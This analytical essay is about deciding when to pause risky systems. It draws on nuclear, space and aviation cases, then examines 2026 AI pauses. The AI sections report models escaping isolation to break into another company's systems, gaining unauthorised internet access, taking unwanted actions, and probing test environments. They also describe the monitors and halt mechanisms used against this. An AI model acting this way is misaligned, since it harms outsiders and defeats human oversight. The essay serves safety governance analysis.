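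In slides on self-driving cars, Koopman (2021) uses the claim "System avoids pedestrians". One possible indicator of whether this holds is how often a car enters a buffer zone around a pedestrian. If it does so too often, its developers can no longer rely on their argument that it keeps its distance, even if it has never hit anyone. Koopman and Kane's advice after such a breach is to "update your safety argument".

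Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions, while leading indicators count warning signs, such as intrusions into the buffer zone. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. Waymo's cars, for example, could have an excellent crash record overall and still be unable to handle construction zones, because such zones make up only a small part of their driving. A record of wrongly entered zones would reveal this problem before the crash record did.

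A breach does not always require an immediate response from the vehicle. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the developers expected, so they have to look at the whole fleet and decide how many incidents are too many. If the true rate equals the allowance and incidents occur independently, a fleet has a 26% chance of two or more incidents in 100 million kilometres, and only a 2% chance of four or more. A trigger at four would therefore cause few false alarms, but if the true rate were three times the allowance, it would miss the problem 65% of the time. A trigger at two would miss it only 20% of the time.

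No threshold avoids both errors, so the developers have to decide which one is worse. If the trigger leads only to an investigation or a minor restriction, they can tolerate many false alarms and should set it low. If it grounds the fleet, each false alarm causes major disruption. Ratiu and colleagues describe a similar range of responses to a breach, from slowing vehicles or keeping them out of certain areas to grounding them all in an extreme case.

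Ratiu and colleagues also point out that a claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. A large safety case contains too many claims for engineers to monitor them all, and by the time they have analysed a breach, it may be too late to prevent harm. They therefore propose indicators for the indicators. For example, engineers could look for accidents that occurred without an earlier breach, since each one reveals a gap in the leading indicators. This can improve later indicators, but it comes too late to prevent the accident that revealed the gap.

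### The parts of a workable pause

Besides a trigger, a pause needs someone with the authority to order it, a time limit, a question to answer and a condition for restarting.

The trigger for a more drastic response should require stronger evidence. Suppose engineers estimate *p* at 0.5%, which in the example is too low for a restriction. An observation that is two and a half times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true would raise *p* to about 1.25%, the point at which a restriction becomes worthwhile. To justify a halt, the observation would have to be more than 160 times as likely. One car entering a closed lane may therefore be enough for a restriction but not for a halt. Staff also need a way to report doubts that do not match any trigger, since a list of triggers can be as incomplete as a list of hazards.

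The authority to pause an operation should not rest only with people who lose money if it stops and suffer little of the harm if it continues and something goes wrong. A safety officer who is accountable only for accidents has the opposite bias, because other people bear the losses from a needless pause. Whoever holds the authority must be able to use it before anyone has proved danger. One solution is to let the safety officer order a short pause alone, but require a second person, accountable for both accidents and needless pauses, to approve an extension.

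A time limit controls the cost of a pause. In the example, a ten-week halt costs $50 million, as much as one week of running with a false claim. When the limit expires, a new decision should be required to either restart the system or extend the pause. An automatic restart would let an operator win by delaying the investigation, and an automatic extension would let a critic do the same. Steel warns against using uncertainty as a reason to keep delaying precautions, and an endless investigation would be just as bad.

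Investigators must be able to answer the question during the pause, and the answer must be able to change the decision. "Does the car recognise a lane closed by cones at night?" is a better question than "Is the car safe?", because some doubt about safety will always remain. If investigators need data from real roads and every car is in the garage, they should consider a restriction that lets a few cars drive with a person ready to take over.

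The restart condition should state how much evidence is enough, and the organisation should set it before the results arrive so that nobody can lower the standard to fit them. Suppose *p* is 20% and Waymo's engineers have restricted the cars. They believe that if the claim about construction zones is false, the cars will fail in at least one zone in 100. Cars with such a fault would have at most a 5% chance of passing 300 realistic, independent tests, so 300 passes would reduce *p* to about 1.2%, just low enough to lift the restriction. But if the fault appeared in only one zone in 1,000, the cars would have a 74% chance of passing, and *p* would fall only to about 16%. A rarer fault would also do less damage, so the engineers have to decide how common a fault must be to matter before they choose the number of tests. If they repair the cars during the pause, they have to start the count again.

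## How nuclear, space and aviation organisations have acted on doubt

Operators of US nuclear power plants routinely decide what to do about doubtful equipment, and they usually keep the reactor running. NASA in 1986 and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2018 also let flights go ahead despite serious doubts, and people died. In 2010 European authorities instead closed much of the continent's airspace because nobody could tell them how much volcanic ash a jet engine can tolerate.

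### Degraded equipment in US nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors. Each licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must be able to work while the reactor runs. According to the NRC's *Operability Guidance*, if a plant fails to meet one of these requirements, its owner must shut the reactor down or follow the remedies the specifications permit.

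This is simple when a pump has plainly broken, but harder when it still runs although it vibrates, or when an engineer finds a mistake in an old calculation. A senior operator on the shift then makes an operability determination, which is a decision about whether the equipment can still do its safety job. Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations & Functionality Assessments for Conditions Adverse to Quality or Safety* (2015), the operator needed a "reasonable expectation", based on evidence, that it could. The NRC called this a high standard but did not require certainty. Equipment could pass even if it had become somewhat more likely to fail. The operator had to declare the equipment either operable or inoperable, because there was no category for "unknown".

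The operator made an immediate determination from the best information available, without waiting for detailed studies. If an important fact was missing and the operator could not reasonably expect it to be favourable, the equipment counted as inoperable. If the decision needed confirming, engineers then made a prompt determination. This had no fixed deadline, but the NRC thought engineers could often finish it within 24 hours, and that a few hours might be appropriate for the most important equipment.

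One of the NRC's examples is an emergency diesel generator that passes its monthly test. The test lasts only a few hours, but in an accident the generator might have to run for 30 days. If vibration data suggest that a bearing would not last that long, the plant must reassess the generator at once, even though it could probably pass several more tests.

Once the operator declares equipment inoperable, a time limit starts. The table gives some of these limits from the NRC's standard specifications for reactors designed by Westinghouse. The first two rows are examples the NRC uses to explain the rules. In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot.

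| Situation | Time allowed | If the plant misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One pump is inoperable | 7 days to restore it | Hot standby within 6 hours, cold shutdown within 36 |
| One or more valves are inoperable | 4 hours to restore them | Hot standby within 6 hours, hot shutdown within 12 |
| The core's measured reactivity differs from the prediction by more than 1% | 7 days to re-evaluate the safety analysis and set restrictions | Hot standby within 6 hours |

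If the specifications provide no remedy, for example because a second pump has failed, the operators must begin shutting down the reactor within an hour, reach hot standby within 7 hours and reach cold shutdown within 37. They may stop the shutdown if they repair the fault in time.

The third row deals directly with an assurance deficit. Reactivity describes how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away. If it differs from the prediction, the engineers misunderstood the core, even if nothing has broken. They have a week to find out whether their safety analysis still holds.

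The specifications also cover missing evidence. If operators discover that they missed a required test, they may wait up to 24 hours or one normal test interval, whichever is longer, before they must treat the requirement as unmet. For a test due every 92 days, they could have another 92 days. They may wait only if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and they must evaluate the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours.

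Such allowances keep a missing record from causing a shutdown. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $1 million a day while idle. Shutting down also disturbs the plant, and in severe weather it could weaken an already strained electricity grid. The NRC can therefore excuse a temporary breach when a shutdown would bring no safety benefit. Plants may also use compensatory measures, such as closer monitoring, until they finish a repair.

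The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), which the NRC still listed as current in April 2026, sets the standard at "reasonable assurance", although plants may keep the older phrase. A more important change is in what starts the process. In 2015, finding a degraded, nonconforming or unanalysed condition was enough to start it. Now operators may presume that equipment works until they find a condition with a more than trivial effect on its function. An inspector's question does not remove that presumption, and an inspector who challenges a determination should bring credible technical evidence that the plant has not already considered.

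The change protects plants from endless questions, but it puts more of the burden on the person with the doubt. That person may be worried because the evidence does not exist. The operator who decides also works for the company that loses money in a shutdown. The fixed deadlines limit this conflict of interest only after the operator has declared the equipment inoperable.

### Too much caution in British safety cases

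*Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a voluntary guide that British nuclear operators wrote for one another through the Safety Case Forum, defines conservatism as staying on the safe side of the best estimate. It encourages engineers to be conservative where they are uncertain, but argues that too much conservatism can be "the enemy of safety".

One reason is that the effects of cautious assumptions multiply. An engineer who estimates the radiation dose from an accident may need to know how much material is present, how much escapes and how much the filters catch. If each figure is ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. Extra precautions based on such a figure can expose maintenance workers to radiation in order to prevent a dose that was greatly overestimated, or delay the removal of dangerous material.

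The guide describes a store of radioactive packages that give off heat. Engineers asked specialists whether the packages would release radioactivity if the ventilation failed. After four weeks the specialists answered that they could not prove a release was impossible. The engineers so assumed one would happen, and spent several more weeks planning an extra fan, a backup generator, strict operating rules and an annual emergency exercise before asking the specialists again. The first analysis had ignored heat conduction and assumed that nobody would ever restore the ventilation. A fuller analysis showed that no release could reasonably occur.

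The statement "We cannot prove that it won't happen" reflected how little work the specialists had done, but the engineers read it as a finding about the packages. A few more days of analysis at the start would have cost far less than the precautions.

The operators also give an example of too little caution. In one safety case, the writer knew of two fires at a facility in ten years but assumed a rate of one in 10,000 years, arguing that new precautions would prevent any more. The assumed rate is 2,000 times lower than the recorded one. The operators say their guide contains more examples of excessive caution because that is currently the more apparent tendency. They give no count to support this, and their companies pay for the precautions.

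### Challenger, January 1986

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. The evening before the launch, Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather.

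The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985. That flight had come back with jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had passed the first one. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, compared sealing a joint with cold, stiff rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge, and he feared that the rings would seal too slowly.

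Engineers and managers discussed this by telephone from 8:45 p.m. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed the call from their testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended no launch below 53°F. Someone pointed out that gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage at 53°F had been much worse. NASA asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not, although he had been trying to get better data since October.

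George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. He argued that NASA might have to wait until April under such a rule.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. At about 11 p.m. they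 told NASA that the data were inconclusive and recommended launching.

Lund told the commission that contractors had always had to show NASA that they were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and his company could not. Boisjoly remembered it the same way. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, because five of the seals did not fail. Cold made a failure more likely but not certain, and nobody on the call had asked how likely a failure would have to be to justify a delay.

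Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider, and Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission nevertheless concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

The engineers' case was stronger than they realised. That day, the managers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals, which showed no clear pattern. A pattern emerged when the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident included the flights without damage.

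| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the seals |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This overstates the evidence a little, because the commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data. The table also covers damage rather than failure, and includes no flights anywhere near 26°F. But it was enough to show that damage had been more common on colder flights and that this launch would be colder still.

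The reassuring arguments were also weaker than they looked. NASA had classed the joint since 1982 as having no backup, yet the managers were relying on its second ring as one. In April 1985 a similar joint in a booster's nozzle had lost 0.171 inches of rubber, although a later model put the maximum at 0.070. Mulloy had responded with a launch constraint, a formal bar to flying until somebody resolved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for six flights in a row. All six returned safely, which made the next waiver look more reasonable, a pattern Feynman called "a kind of Russian roulette".

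By the time of *Challenger*'s final review, the constraint was no longer visible. In December, a Thiokol engineer had requested its closure while his team was still trying to fix the design, and NASA staff then marked the problem as closed. When the commission asked the engineer why he had made the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy called the closure an error. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials never heard about the constraint or about Thiokol's objections.

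A delay could have been short, since earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy was right that a permanent 53°F rule would have been a serious restriction, but NASA could have postponed that launch without adopting such a rule. A 40°F minimum would have been a middle position. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could understand an objection to the 53°F minimum but not a launch below 40°F, the lowest temperature for which he understood the motor to have been qualified.

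The replacement shuttle cost about $1.7 billion. Assuming a day's delay cost $1 million, the cost of the vehicle alone would have justified waiting if the cold raised the chance of losing it by more than about 1 in 1,700. The shuttles did not fly again until September 1988.

### Boeing 737 MAX, October 2018 to March 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, thirteen minutes after take-off from Jakarta, and killed all 189 people on board. Less than five months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and on both flights a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

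After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for this kind of failure. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a change to the MCAS software. According to Good Morning America, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if nobody changed the software.

Fifteen crashes in 45 years is one every three years, which no regulator would accept for a single fault. But the FAA was deciding whether the aircraft could keep flying in the months before the repair. At a steady rate, the chance of at least one crash in the 19 weeks between the two accidents is about 11%. The fleet was also much smaller than it would later become, and with a tenth as many aircraft the chance falls to about 1%. The estimate could therefore support a repair without supporting an immediate grounding.

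The estimate was probably far too low. A second crash so soon could have happened even if its chance was only 1%, but it was much more likely if the analysis had missed something. The FAA should have added the risk that its argument was wrong, as Ord and colleagues' formula implies. One important assumption was how well pilots would cope. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and Good Morning America reports that US accident investigators found that multiple alarms had bombarded both crews.

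The FAA may also have lacked information that Boeing had. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says investigators concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the agency. They also blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* notes that Republican members called it partisan.

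China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and European authorities did so a day later, before anyone had established the cause. The FAA at first said its review had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the fleet on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash, when satellite tracking and evidence from the wreckage showed similarities between the two flights. The FAA had waited for evidence of danger, whereas the other regulators thought that two similar crashes of a new aircraft were reason enough to stop flying it until somebody explained them.

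US airlines could not carry passengers on the aircraft again until late 2020. Boeing lost billions of dollars, according to Levin (2020) in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*. If the aircraft had been grounded in November 2018, the 157 people who died on the Ethiopian flight would not have been on a 737 MAX. That grounding would also have been expensive, but Boeing had to repair the software anyway, so much of the cost would only have come earlier.

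### The volcanic ash closure, April 2010

On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash towards Europe. Over the next few days authorities closed most airspace over northern and central Europe. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in a week, which disrupted the journeys of some 10 million passengers. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, estimated their lost revenue at $1.7 billion.

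Volcanic ash can melt inside a jet engine and choke it. A British Airways 747 lost all four engines over Indonesia in 1982, and a KLM 747 lost all four over Alaska in 1989. Both crews restarted engines and landed. But nobody had established how much ash an engine could safely take in. The international guidance was to avoid ash altogether, which worked where pilots could fly around a plume but worked badly when thin ash covered some of the busiest airspace in the world.

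The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to fly. Several airlines flew aircraft without passengers and reported no damage, but Finnish fighter jets that flew on 15 April came back with melted ash in their engines. Both results were weak evidence about the risk to airliners. By the 3/*n* rule, 40 flights without damage are still compatible with damage on about 7% of flights, and the fighters may have met thicker ash than an airliner would.

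On 20 April, after talks with engine manufacturers, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority replaced the total halt to flights with a restriction based on a measurable quantity, the concentration of ash in the air. It allowed flights where forecasts put the ash below 2 milligrams per cubic metre, with extra inspections of the aircraft. In May it allowed flights of limited duration at up to 4 milligrams, provided that the airline presented a safety case and its manufacturers agreed. The forecasts were still uncertain because they came from a computer model of how the ash would spread.

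Manufacturers could not have run a large new programme of engine tests in six days, so the threshold must have rested mainly on existing data and their engineers' judgement. The authorities could therefore probably have agreed on a threshold before the eruption. Manufacturers had little reason to offer a figure earlier, since they would have shared the blame for an accident and gained nothing from the extra flights. The closure gave airlines and governments a strong reason to press them for a figure.

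### Stopping too late and stopping too widely

Thiokol and the group at the British store both fell back on a default rule when they did not know whether something would fail. The *Challenger* launch went ahead because Thiokol could not prove that a failure would happen, while the British group spent weeks on needless planning because it could not rule one out. In both cases, someone could have asked what further work would reduce the uncertainty and how long it would take. For *Challenger*, an hour spent plotting every flight against temperature might have been enough.

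The decision to stop flights on the first day of the ash closure was defensible, even though the closure was expensive and no airliner crashed. If a life is worth $10 million, close to the figure US regulators use, the airlines' lost revenue equals the value of 170 lives, about as many people as a medium-sized airliner carries. By this rough measure, the closure was worthwhile if ash would have brought down one such aircraft in the 100,000 flights that airlines cancelled. Test flights could not have ruled out so small a risk, since the 3/*n* rule would require about 300,000 of them. The more costly mistake was to have no threshold ready, so that authorities had to treat thin ash like thick ash.

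The other decisions were also harder because there was no intermediate response. NASA's managers argued over whether to launch immediately or accept a rule that might ground the shuttle until spring. The FAA warned pilots, but the warning was a weak restriction because it relied on frightened crews to respond correctly within seconds. US nuclear plants have an advantage because engineers and regulators agreed on the repair times before anything broke.

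### Why these cases give no error rates

Accident investigators work backwards from a disaster to look for warnings, and they usually find some. They found Boisjoly's memoranda, the FAA's estimate and an open entry in the Nimrod's hazard log. Such findings do not show how often doubts lead to accidents. If engineers raise 1,000 serious doubts and two lead to accidents, the accident reports will describe the two ignored warnings and omit the other 998 doubts.

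A successful precaution usually leaves no evidence that it was needed, as the shuttle programme illustrates. Six flights with waived constraints returned safely before *Challenger*. If NASA had halted any of them, critics could have cited the other safe flights as evidence that the halt was unnecessary. If Thiokol had held to its advice on 27 January, the shuttle might have flown safely on a warmer day, and Boisjoly might have been remembered as the engineer who delayed a launch.

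Hindsight also changes how people describe their own decisions. The commission considered it "highly unlikely" that the officials in charge would have launched had they known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would have waited. He testified after seven people had died, when few people would have admitted that they would still have launched. The seal damage at 53°F looks decisive now, but on the night before the launch it was one of the many worries that NASA dealt with before every flight.

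To estimate how often organisations stop too late or too widely, researchers would need a record of every serious doubt, including those that proved unfounded, along with the decision made and what happened next. US nuclear plants may come closest to having such a record. Researchers could count how often equipment failed after an operator had declared it operable, and how often a plant shut down over equipment that turned out to be sound. But under the 2015 guidance, a ticked box could be enough to document an immediate determination, which would leave a record of the operator's decision but not the reasons.

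## How AI developers have acted on doubt

Developers of the most capable AI models often cannot tell whether a new model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Since 2025, some have treated this doubt as reason enough for stricter safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI halted parts of its training and testing, partly because of what a model might be able to do and partly because models had already escaped its controls.

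### When nobody can rule a danger out

A developer's safety policy usually defines capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. If a model fails tasks that anyone with the dangerous ability would manage, it probably has not reached the threshold. If it does well, whether it has reached the threshold may still be unclear, because real weapons work includes harder steps that the tasks leave out. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, the developer then applies the stronger safeguards as if the model had reached it.

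Anthropic acted on doubt in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. It adopted them as a "precautionary and provisional" step, without having determined whether the model needed them. Some made it harder to steal the model's weights, the internal numbers that define it. Others limited its use for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic expected these to block only a very narrow set of topics. In *Claude 4 You*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defended the decision, arguing that a developer that might soon need such safeguards needs them now.

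This is a good argument where the harm would be irreversible. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so better security may be useless if it is added only after the danger is proven. The precaution also had a smaller downside than withholding the model. If Anthropic's doubt was unfounded, the company spent money on unnecessary security and blocked some harmless questions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. The company treats the results of a single round of tests as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, because users may later get more out of it with better tools. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was assuming new models could pose a "high" risk.

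If a developer assumes every new model has crossed a threshold, that threshold no longer helps it tell models apart, and the next one up matters more. OpenAI's next level is "Critical", where a false alarm can delay training as well as release. The rule also covers only the dangers the developer has listed, and the developer chooses which test results would rule them out.

### Promises to halt

UK government guidance from 2023 advised AI companies to set risk thresholds in advance and to be prepared to pause development or release if the matching safeguards were not in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found similar promises in the policies of leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Typically, the developer promises to halt development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards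 are ready. The wording differs between companies, but such a promise allows a developer to continue if it judges its safeguards adequate, however dangerous the model would be without them.

Anthropic relied on this condition in August 2026, when it announced that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

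Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that this version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI could therefore lower its standard when commercial pressure is high.

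Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, a developer may also proceed only if it judges a model's systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must first add safeguards and assess the risks again, and it may have to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises how the company follows the code, these risks include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI commits not to release a model if the remaining risk is too high. It also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Those conditions could serve as triggers, but the company largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable.

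### OpenAI's pauses from spring to August 2026

OpenAI had given some employees limited access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, but paused that access after the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not predicted. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When engineers replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity.

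OpenAI then restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks. The replay was a weak test because it used situations like those that had prompted the safeguards, but it gave OpenAI something definite to check before restarting.

In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers in jobs where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of job separately before allowing that kind to resume.

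On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on the newest models intended for release. Meanwhile, engineers strengthened the research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended the monitoring.

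OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. Many other jobs involving Astra waited until engineers could move them to more secure environments, and safety research went first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that work on customer products continued.

OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches. When it detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

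OpenAI's 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove before the *Challenger* launch that the shuttle was not ready. The rule suits training runs because stopping one for an hour costs money but rarely endangers anyone. Much depends on how strictly staff interpret "conclusively", since those who are tired of false alarms or worried about a deadline may dismiss a real one.

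On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had started applying stricter safeguards more than three weeks before it was sure it needed them. One correct suspicion does not show how often such suspicions are right, but waiting for proof in this case would have left a dangerous model under weaker controls.

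### The September pause

On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for another two and a half hours, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

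If the August rule applied to this run, staff should have paused it within half an hour of the alert unless they had shown the alert to be false. The monitoring worked quickly, but staff were slow either to decide on a pause or to carry it out. OpenAI has since made the pause automatic when a monitor detects that a research model has reached the internet. A central system called Control Room can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models stops.

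The 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem. An agent that acts once every ten seconds could take about 90 actions in the 15 minutes before an alert, and three or four more after the order. Faster stopping therefore helps most when detection is also fast.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The delay directly affected customers and revenue, whereas the August pause had left product work running.

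### How well the pauses were designed

The table compares the two longer pauses by the parts that a workable pause needs.

| Part | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A possible Critical cyber ability, soon after the July break-in | A research model's limited internet access |
| Authority | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time limit | Two weeks for some training, with the largest run on hold indefinitely | None announced, and the pause lasted 11 days |
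| Question | Can the research environments and monitoring contain the models? | How did the model get out, and have engineers closed the gap? |
| Restart condition | Stricter security for each job, and more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Confidence in "additional safeguards" |

The August trigger was better because OpenAI had defined the Critical threshold before it had a model that might reach it. But the July break-in makes it hard to tell how much the threshold contributed. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, although it named both events in its announcement as reasons for urgency.

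The question in September was better because engineers can find out how a model reached the internet and test whether the same route still works. They closed the gap and added barriers in two independent layers. It is much harder to establish whether a model is aligned, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. A run paused until there is "more evidence of alignment" could restart after a few favourable tests or remain on hold for years.

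The restart conditions were weak in both cases. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition depends on the company's confidence rather than on anything it must observe. A better condition would have required, for example, that a separate team attack the repaired environment for a fixed number of hours without getting out.

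### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

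In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and a review that a model and its safeguards must pass before employees use the model outside the isolated research environment, and again before OpenAI releases it to the public. According to 日本時事新聞, the company may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short.

Feakins and colleagues had complained that AI safety cases mostly justify finished models. A safety case for training partly addresses this complaint, because engineers can still change the run while they write the case. But the developer could write one to justify a decision it has already made, as happened with the Nimrod, and wanting to resume an expensive run would encourage it to do so.

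The first review deserves the most scrutiny. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once employees start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI can no longer rely mainly on isolation, so the safety case depends much more on the model's alignment, which is harder to demonstrate.

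### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic has preferred restrictions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a program that watches for a model aggressively probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of its recent evaluations. In those that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems that the model was not supposed to reach. It did find configuration errors that models had used.

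On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It acted because of harm or potential harm to outsiders who had not agreed to be part of a test, and it had the authority to do so itself. The suspension restricted the evaluations rather than halting them, because they could continue offline.

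A restriction like this can last for months with tolerable drawbacks, so a time limit matters less than it does for a halt, and the restart condition matters more. Models in public use work on the live internet, so offline tests are less realistic than live ones. The suspension protects website owners but removes one way of learning how a model will behave after release. Anthropic could recover some of that information by testing on realistic copies of websites, or by first restoring access for a few closely watched evaluations.

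### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious criticism is that OpenAI judges itself. It chose the thresholds, interpreted the tests, ordered the pauses and decided when to restart. Its safety group and board committee provide some separation, but both belong to the organisation that gains from a release. OpenAI can reply that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on the July break-in, and that outside parties test its most capable models before release. It has also asked for mandatory national safety rules and supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. These proposals would address the criticism, but they do not make the 2026 decisions independent.

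A second criticism is that a pause achieves little if competitors continue. Anthropic did not join the August pause, and in September President Donald Trump declared that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI acknowledges that a company that holds back alone can lose ground, in the proposal described in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It wants all leading developers to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds, but the proposal does not yet specify the thresholds or how a developer would pass the first check. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds that governments would have to change developers' incentives and help with monitoring.

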